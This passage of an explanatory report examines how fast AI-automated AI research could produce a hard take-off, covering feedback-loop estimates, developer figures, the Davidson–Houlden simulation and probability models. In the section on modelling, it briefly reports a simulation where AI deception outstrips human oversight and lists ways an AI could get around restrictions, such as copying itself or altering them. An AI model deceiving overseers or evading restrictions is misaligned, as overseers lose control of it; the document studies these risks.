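The loop strength of 0.56 and Tadepalli's returns of 1.07 are compatible because they describe different stages of automation. The 0.56 estimate implies that doubling efficiency today raises research effort by only 48 per cent. If AI did all the research, the same doubling would double research effort, so the loop could become stronger with further automation.

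### What developers and surveys report

Developers publish several figures on AI's role in their research, but they mostly measure their own work, and each figure measures something different. Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the figures in the following table. The share of research that Claude leads comes from a post Anthropic published in September 2026.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
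|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimates of their productivity with Claude | about 4 times as high |
| METR | Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64 per cent in April 2026, against 50 per cent for models from 2025 |
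| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26 per cent in August 2026, against under 1 per cent in February |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power that goes on AI coding | up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

None of these is the elasticity needed for the calibration. An engineer who adds eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make eight times as much progress, and people may misjudge how much AI helps them. A 2025 METR study found that AI tools made experienced software developers less productive.

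Anthropic estimated the share of its research work that Claude leads by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by staff time and using its own models to rate how far AI had automated each. The share rose quickly, from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but a change in who does the work can have a smaller effect on the speed of research.

If companies need tasks in fixed proportions, research would run at no more than 1.35 times its original speed, even with Claude doing its 26 per cent instantly and for free. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, the limit is about 2.2 times. This calculation leaves out any speed-up from AI on tasks that people still lead.

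The same figures allow a rough check of Tadepalli's capability returns, which measure whether human-only tasks disappear fast enough to permit an explosion. If the human-only share fell from 99 to 74 per cent in six months, Tadepalli's formula gives returns of 1.7, compared with the paper's central estimate of 3.45. But the paper attributes only 46 per cent of recent growth in time horizons to better software, and the rest to more computing power. If the same split applies here, the returns from software alone are 0.8, below the threshold of 1. Two data points can't support a firm conclusion, especially since Claude leads this work under human supervision and hasn't fully automated it.

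OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. The system's results are evidence that AI can do substantial pieces of research, but they don't show how much faster the next system will arrive.

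A METR experiment comes closer to measuring the loop. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and METR compared their gains with what human work would have achieved for the same money. Human work cost about 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements for less, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that extra AI labour soon brings little benefit. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about other tasks or newer models.

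### What a present-day estimate can't settle

Even a perfect measurement of today's feedback loop would not establish how strong it will be later. As Ord showed for growth laws in general, whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, and all the measurements come from its lowest part. Suppose that r is 1.07 now but falls by 0.01 with each doubling of efficiency. It then drops below 1 after about seven doublings, when efficiency has risen roughly 130-fold. If r instead rises, a loop that looks too weak today could become self-sustaining. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero at the physical limits of software, but they see no good reason to think those limits lie just above human level.

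When r is close to 1, small errors can also reverse the forecast. Tadepalli considers it plausible that research effort grew anywhere from 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold a year. With the central estimate of efficiency growth, the slower rate implies an r of 1.44, which means accelerating growth, and the faster rate implies an r of 0.80, which means slowing growth.

Such an error matters more to whether an asymptote exists than to whether a hard take-off occurs. The next table shows the results of Jones's equation for both values when AI does all the research and β is 0.3.

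| First doubling of efficiency | Thousandfold rise if r is 0.80 | Thousandfold rise if r is 1.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 weeks | 24 weeks | 14 weeks |

With a limit of six months, neither value of r produces a hard take-off in the first row, and both do in the second. The pace of research when AI takes over matters more here than whether r is above 1. Eth and Davidson give a more extreme case where r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Growth slows from the start, but capacity still doubles about 30 times in the first year, and the first ten doublings take about six weeks.

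Burtsev uses three imaginary research environments to show how fast progress differs from a self-amplifying loop. In each environment, several laboratories or groups of countries develop AI. The environments differ in how hard these developers work and how much they learn from one another.

| Environment | Research effort | Time until AGI | From AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1 | 10.4 years | 6.1 years |
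| Open exchange | 0.8 | 9.75 years | 2.8 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 9.0 years | 4.45 years |

Global competition reaches AGI first because it has the most research effort. Open exchange has the least effort but the fastest take-off, because each laboratory's discoveries help the others. Someone judging only by the speed of progress before AGI would wrongly expect global competition to have the fastest take-off. The environments also differ in how long improvements take to speed up research. All the numbers are illustrative.

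Burtsev recommends comparing successive development cycles to see whether each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next. This requires measuring separately how much AI helps, what share of its ideas survive testing and reach the next system, and how much harder research is becoming. A benchmark score combines all three with the effects of hiring and larger computers.

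### Measurements that would help

Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power for experiments to their research teams. Comparing the teams' progress would show how far labour can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data. Such trials are expensive, so companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people.

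An even cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or twice as much of both. The answers could reveal a severe bottleneck, but they would not measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, precisely. If labour and experiments have equal weights, doubling labour alone adds nothing to progress when σ is 0, but adds 40 per cent when it is 0.9, 41 per cent when it is 1 and 46 per cent when it is 2. No manager could tell the last three apart. Asking about a hundredfold increase would distinguish them much better, but managers have never experienced one.

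A randomised trial could also measure the response of research effort to capability, the missing number in the calibration. The company would give some researchers a more capable model than others and compare their output. If the two models were only one index point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a gain of 9 per cent from one of 15 per cent, which is difficult when individual output varies a lot. With models eight points apart, the same precision per point would require a sixty-fourth as many researchers, but the result would be an average over those eight points, which could hide a recent rise in the response.

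Figures on spending would be easier to provide. Companies could publish how much of their research budget goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI researchers, and how quickly each is growing. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the cost of running AI researchers and assumed it was small. If it had averaged 5 per cent of spending while growing 100-fold in six months, as OpenAI's figure suggests, research effort would have grown about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and the calculated returns would be 0.73 instead of 1. Growth this abrupt would also violate the assumption of steady progress, so even the corrected figure would be unreliable.

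Measuring efficiency also requires better data. Companies could report the computing power used to train models released since 2024 and test new algorithms at several scales, to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues, is about measuring automation in AI research. Burtsev describes proposals to apply such measures to whole organisations, tracking how widely researchers use AI, how they spend their time and how AI assistance affects later scientific and engineering progress. The first two can reveal growing automation early, but only the third measures the feedback itself. To estimate it, a company would need to know how quickly it would have progressed without AI, which is why randomised trials are valuable.

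None of the elasticities contains a unit of time, so developers would also have to report their generation times, as Ord suggests, before anyone could calculate a crossing time from the strength of the loop.

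## From a model to a probability

Even perfect measurements of the feedback loop would not give the probability of a hard take-off. Someone would still have to choose a model, use the measurements to calculate the crossing time, and decide how far to trust the model. The calculation can be mathematically certain, but the other two steps depend on evidence and judgement.

### What a proof settles

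A formal result can prove that a hard take-off is possible, prove that it is impossible, or show what follows from stated assumptions without showing that they are true. Most of the results so far are of the third kind, called conditional. For example, suppose a take-off is hard if capability rises a thousandfold, or just under ten doublings, within six months. If the doubling time never exceeds 18 days during the rise, the rise takes less than 180 days and the take-off is hard. If the doubling time never falls below 19 days, the rise takes at least 189 days and the take-off isn't hard.

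A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic, could verify both statements in moments. This would rule out algebra mistakes, but it would not show how quickly AI above the human level actually doubles in capability, or whether the number A in the proof corresponds to anything in a laboratory.

If some assumptions imply a hard take-off, then a hard take-off is at least as probable as the assumptions. Someone who gives the 18-day assumption a probability of 10 per cent must therefore give a hard take-off at least 10 per cent. A hard take-off could also happen if the assumption is false, since capability might double slowly at first and then very quickly. If its probability in that case is 5 per cent, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 per cent, but both the 10 and the 5 per cent have to come from outside the proof.

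### Cowen's request for a model

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who fear AI to produce a formal model. He argued in a podcast interview with Russ Roberts, linked in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), that they needed to make a more convincing case. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes his request for a mathematical model of "how the world is supposed to end". He had asked well-informed people for one and concluded that some twenty years of discussion had not produced it. With COVID and climate change, he said, anyone can look at the models, dispute their assumptions and test them against data.

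Cowen was wrong that no model existed. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) had already used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Its chain of events includes AI systems that build successively more intelligent ones. But the conditions in a fault tree still need probabilities, and nobody had tested this model against data in the way he described.

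In reply to Cowen, one person built a small simulation in which AI becomes better aligned with human aims at first, then rapidly worse once its skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. According to its builder, Cowen agreed that the simulation was interesting but not evidence. Another person thought that any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows which technical path AI will take. A third pointed to a 2022 model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps towards catastrophe. This person doubted that the model's structure suits the problem.

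One respondent offered 300 dollars for a model much closer to a theory of take-off. The model had to show under which curves of returns to effort AI capability would rise by orders of magnitude in a short time, first on fixed hardware and then with the option of buying more. A model that implied self-improving AI should have destroyed everyone in 1982 would need more work.

### Tests for a model

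That check is one of three that a model should pass before anyone treats its output as evidence. Another is that the conclusion must not be built into the model's form. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of many events that its authors think must all happen. They ask whether this framework is a trick, because a product of many uncertain factors is nearly always small. Ten factors of 80 per cent each give 11 per cent. Someone who expects a fast take-off could list ten things that must all go right to prevent one, also at 80 per cent each, and conclude that a fast take-off has an 89 per cent chance.

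The authors defend the framework by applying it to the year 2100, where it gives about 41 per cent. This shows that the framework can give higher probabilities, but not that every event on the list is necessary, or that the factors properly account for one success making the next more likely. Differential equations can have the same fault. A modeller who writes dA/dt = kA² has assumed singular growth, however carefully they estimate k from the data.

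The 1982 check tests whether a model predicts explosions that didn't happen. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, can rewrite itself. The new version runs faster but applies the same methods, so the gains soon end. A model that predicts an explosion whenever a tool improves itself is therefore wrong. But passing this check is only weak evidence for a model. If AI did almost none of the research before 2020, models with strong and weak returns both predict no explosion by then, so the absence of one doesn't favour either.

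A model used to judge an argument must also contain whatever the argument depends on. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates this with a rocket. Alice has aimed it at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't be used to judge Bob's argument, even if everything else in it is exact. A crude model with a moving Moon might be good enough.

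They apply the method to what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming at it. The extinction-level version is the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether this is true. They ask what a model would need before it could help anyone decide, and find these conditions:

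- The modeller has at least tried to represent reality accurately.
- Things that people care about, such as happiness or harm, are not basic elements of the model. An AI with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" is uninformative.
- The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has at least one way around restrictions: other agents react to it, it can copy itself, the restrictions are part of the environment it can alter, or the environment works in ways its designers don't know about.

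For a rigorous proof, experts must also find strategies in the model and prove that they are near-optimal. This is the only condition the real world doesn't meet. Simple decision problems and some forms of poker meet it but fail others. Since each condition makes a model more complex, Kovarik and colleagues conclude that formal evaluation may be exceedingly difficult. Experiments might require building the dangerous AI. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods might not be able to detect the risk, even if it is real.

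This pessimism applies less to hard take-off. Their paper assumes an arbitrarily powerful AI and examines what it would do, whereas a crossing time concerns how quickly such an AI could appear. A model of the crossing can leave out human values, but it needs the features that take-off arguments depend on, such as a generation time if the dispute is about retraining, or a link from research ability to general ability if the upper level is far superhuman AI. Kovarik and colleagues also accept that separate parts of the problem may be simple enough to model usefully, and speed is a good candidate.

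### The Davidson–Houlden simulation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, is the most explicit attempt to derive a probability from a growth law. Their simulation starts when a developer deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. It assumes that the computing power for research then stays fixed and that nobody slows the process for safety, legal review or a better understanding of the results.

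Software improves in a series of doublings. Each takes

2^(w(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before,

where r is the returns to research when only AI labour grows, and w is the number of times the pace of research doubles when AI labour doubles. If r is 1.2 and w is 0.3, each doubling initially takes about 3 per cent less time than the last. To represent a ceiling, the simulation lowers r by a fixed amount at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. With an initial r of 1.2, progress therefore starts to slow after one-sixth of the distance, measured in doublings.

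The simulation runs many times with parameters drawn at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more AI labour, w | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the ceiling has a uniform distribution. The other three are log-uniform, so ranges with the same ratio between their endpoints are equally likely. For example, an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

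Several estimates of the initial speed-up were higher than Davidson and Houlden's median of 8. Five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and their average corresponds to about 10 times for software. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the figure for software rose to 28. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

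Their median for r starts from 1.4, the value measured for computer vision. They double it because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raise it to about 4 for improvements after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can't move to larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will have declined by the time the simulation begins. Only the first number is a direct measurement of returns to research.

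The results are the probabilities that the explosion compresses several years of AI progress, at the recent rate, into a short period:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57 per cent | 41 per cent |
| At least 10 years | 18 per cent | 12 per cent |

Davidson and Houlden say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. They are more confident that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

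A model with no feedback loop would give nearly the same probability as the simulation for three years of progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so matching three years of overall progress with software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. At a constant pace, this fits into one year if the initial speed-up is at least 6. The chance of drawing such a value is 60 per cent, compared with 57 per cent in the simulation, where progress later speeds up in some draws and slows down in others. Fitting the same progress into four months at a constant pace requires a speed-up of at least 18, which has a probability of 21 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the simulation. The assumptions about feedback therefore matter most for short periods, which are the ones relevant to a hard take-off.

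The simulation doesn't determine how much progress counts as a crossing. Three years separate GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separate ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden expect three years of progress beyond top human researchers to produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many areas. If that is the upper level and the time limit is four months, the probability of a hard take-off is 41 per cent under their assumptions. If the upper level is far superhuman AI and reaching it takes ten years of progress, the probability is 12 per cent.

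They also ran two variants. The first allowed for the time needed to retrain models and gave almost the same results, although in Davidson's separate spreadsheet model retraining made an explosion two or three times as long. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it takes over completely. The probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, partly because this variant starts further from the ceiling and with higher returns.

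### Are the ranges too narrow?

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the evidence was far too thin for such a formal treatment. The objection focused on the ceiling, where Davidson and Houlden allow for a gain of 3 to 30 times from fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm. The reader asked why the gain couldn't be 300 times or 3 million. Known physical limits barely restrict this gain. The reader also feared that people would mistake the equations for evidence about the size of an explosion.

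Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He got the figures by asking knowledgeable people to guess. But he didn't see this as a fault in the model, which has only four lines of code and makes it easy to see how each guess affects the result. He also argued that the paper contained real evidence, for example that r may already be below 1, and that a gain of ten orders of magnitude is very large compared with past gains in machine learning. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim and added warnings about guesswork.

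The ceiling mostly affects the larger explosions. In 40 per cent of the draws, it is less than ten years of progress away, so ten years of progress are impossible. The 18 per cent of runs that achieve it therefore all come from the other 60 per cent, where the success rate is 30 per cent. If every ceiling were at least ten years away, the probability would rise from 18 to around 30 per cent, or more if the ceilings were also further away on average. The three-year result would change less, since even the lowest ceiling in the simulation allows six years. If the objection is right, the ten-year figure is therefore the least reliable, and it is probably too low.

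### Other routes to a number

MTAIR, short for Modeling Transformative AI Risk, maps the disputed claims in the debate and how belief in one should affect belief in another. The part described in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* has four separate outputs, and its authors use them to summarise well-known positions:

| Position | Explosion from feedback | Sudden jump without feedback | Economic growth afterwards | Many comparable AI systems |
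|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | yes | yes | accelerates, with no significant doublings on the way | no |
| Christiano | yes | no | accelerates, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | yes |
| Hanson | no | no | doubles every few weeks or months | yes |
| Sceptic | no | no | doubles over years or longer | yes |

In the map, AI that matches people at nearly all economically relevant mental work leads to a software explosion if three conditions hold. Further gains in intelligence must not become steeply harder, no limit may lie just above the human level, and progress must depend mainly on intelligence rather than on slow physical processes. If each condition has a probability of 70 per cent and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 34 per cent. If the other two are each 90 per cent likely once the first holds, it is 57 per cent. The map also includes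 a hardware route, but not an explosion that needs both better software and better hardware, a gap its authors mention.

Samuel Dylan Martin argued that MTAIR is plausibly the kind of model Cowen wanted, since each step depends on the previous one and some inputs could come from detailed causal models (*All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*). MTAIR makes disagreements easier to locate, but the probabilities still have to come from outside the model.

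Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, directly estimates the chance that each feedback loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. It gives software and chip technology together 75 per cent, and all three loops 90 per cent. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 82.5 per cent for the first two and 96.5 per cent for all three. The note's combined figures are lower because it treats the loops' strengths as correlated. If extra intelligence does little to help research, all of the loops would be weaker.

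The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, relies less on returns to research. For that scenario it estimated how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance, and then how much AI would shorten the work. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 20 per cent probability to an explosion faster than the scenario's median. In a later example from the group, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, a take-off at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent probability of ending in catastrophe. Independent risk assessments and a government limit on each company's risk reduce this to about 40 per cent. The paper presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates, and repeats its main results for a take-off of 36 months. The 75 per cent figure assumes an 18-month take-off, so it can't support a forecast that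 take-off will last that long.

Surveys collect judgements without requiring a shared model. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Participants considered possibilities including a threefold acceleration of AI progress, and said how hypothetical findings would change their forecasts. With only eight experts, a single changed answer can move the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a larger panel's views on how growing use of AI would affect AI research and the leading companies. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University,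 describes a July 2025 workshop where experts still disagreed about how likely a rapid acceleration is.

### Why the numbers can't be averaged

These probabilities refer to different events and assume different things:

| Source | Probability | Event | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 57 per cent | three years of progress within one year | AI does all AI research, computing power is fixed, people cause no delay |
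| Forethought, software loop | 50 per cent | each step in capability comes sooner than the last | AI does all the software research, people cause no delay |
| AI Futures Project's example | 75 per cent | catastrophe | an 18-month take-off at full speed |

The average is 61 per cent, but no event has this probability. Either of the first two events can happen without the other, although they sound alike. If full automation makes software progress eight times as fast and the pace then stays constant, a year brings four years' worth of overall progress without any acceleration. If automation only doubles the pace and each later step comes slightly sooner than the last, progress accelerates but may take several years to bring three years' worth of gains.

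Forecasters can mean different events by "fast take-off", because Bostrom defines it in terms of AI capability and Christiano in terms of economic output. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), people who expect a gradual take-off generally think capability and output will rise closely together, while those who expect a rapid one think the two could diverge. Two forecasters could therefore both give a probability of 30 per cent and still disagree widely about what will happen.

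Probabilities for different events can sometimes be multiplied together. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will eventually do all AI research, and a 50 per cent chance that people then let it run without delay. With Davidson and Houlden's 41 per cent for three years of progress in four months, the product is 16 per cent. With their 12 per cent for ten years of progress, it is 5 per cent, so the choice of upper level alone changes the answer by a factor of about three. Both products are minimum values for a hard take-off under the chosen definition, because one could also happen in other ways, such as through growing computing power.

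### Uncertainty about the growth law

Varying only a simulation's parameters leaves out uncertainty about its equation. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that AI has just reached human level and that its capability will take two months to double. Define a hard take-off as a thousandfold rise in capability within six months. Suppose also that past data fit a power law, dA/dt = kA^p, with the growth exponent p estimated at 1.1 and a standard error of 0.1.

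One analyst assumes that the same law continues and that only p is uncertain. The rise takes 15 months if p is 1.1 and nine months if p is 1.3. It takes less than six months only if p is above 1.57, which is nearly five standard errors from the estimate. If p is normally distributed, the probability of a hard take-off is about one in 800,000.

A second analyst accepts the same data but thinks the law may change once AI does the research. She gives equal weight to the old law and to one in which p is 2 from the human level upwards. Under the new law, the rise takes four months, so her probability is 50 per cent. If she gave the new law a weight of only 5 per cent, her probability would be 5 per cent, still about 40,000 times the first analyst's.

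The two laws are identical below the human level, so more data from there would only make the first analyst more confident. The second analyst has to base the weights on other evidence, such as experiments on how much research AI can do, or on judgement about whether automation changes the growth law.

Observers could tell the two laws apart by watching the take-off, but only late in it. The first doubling takes two months under both laws. The second takes one month if p is 2 and almost two if p is 1.1. If p is 2, the second doubling ends after three months, and the model reaches infinity after four.
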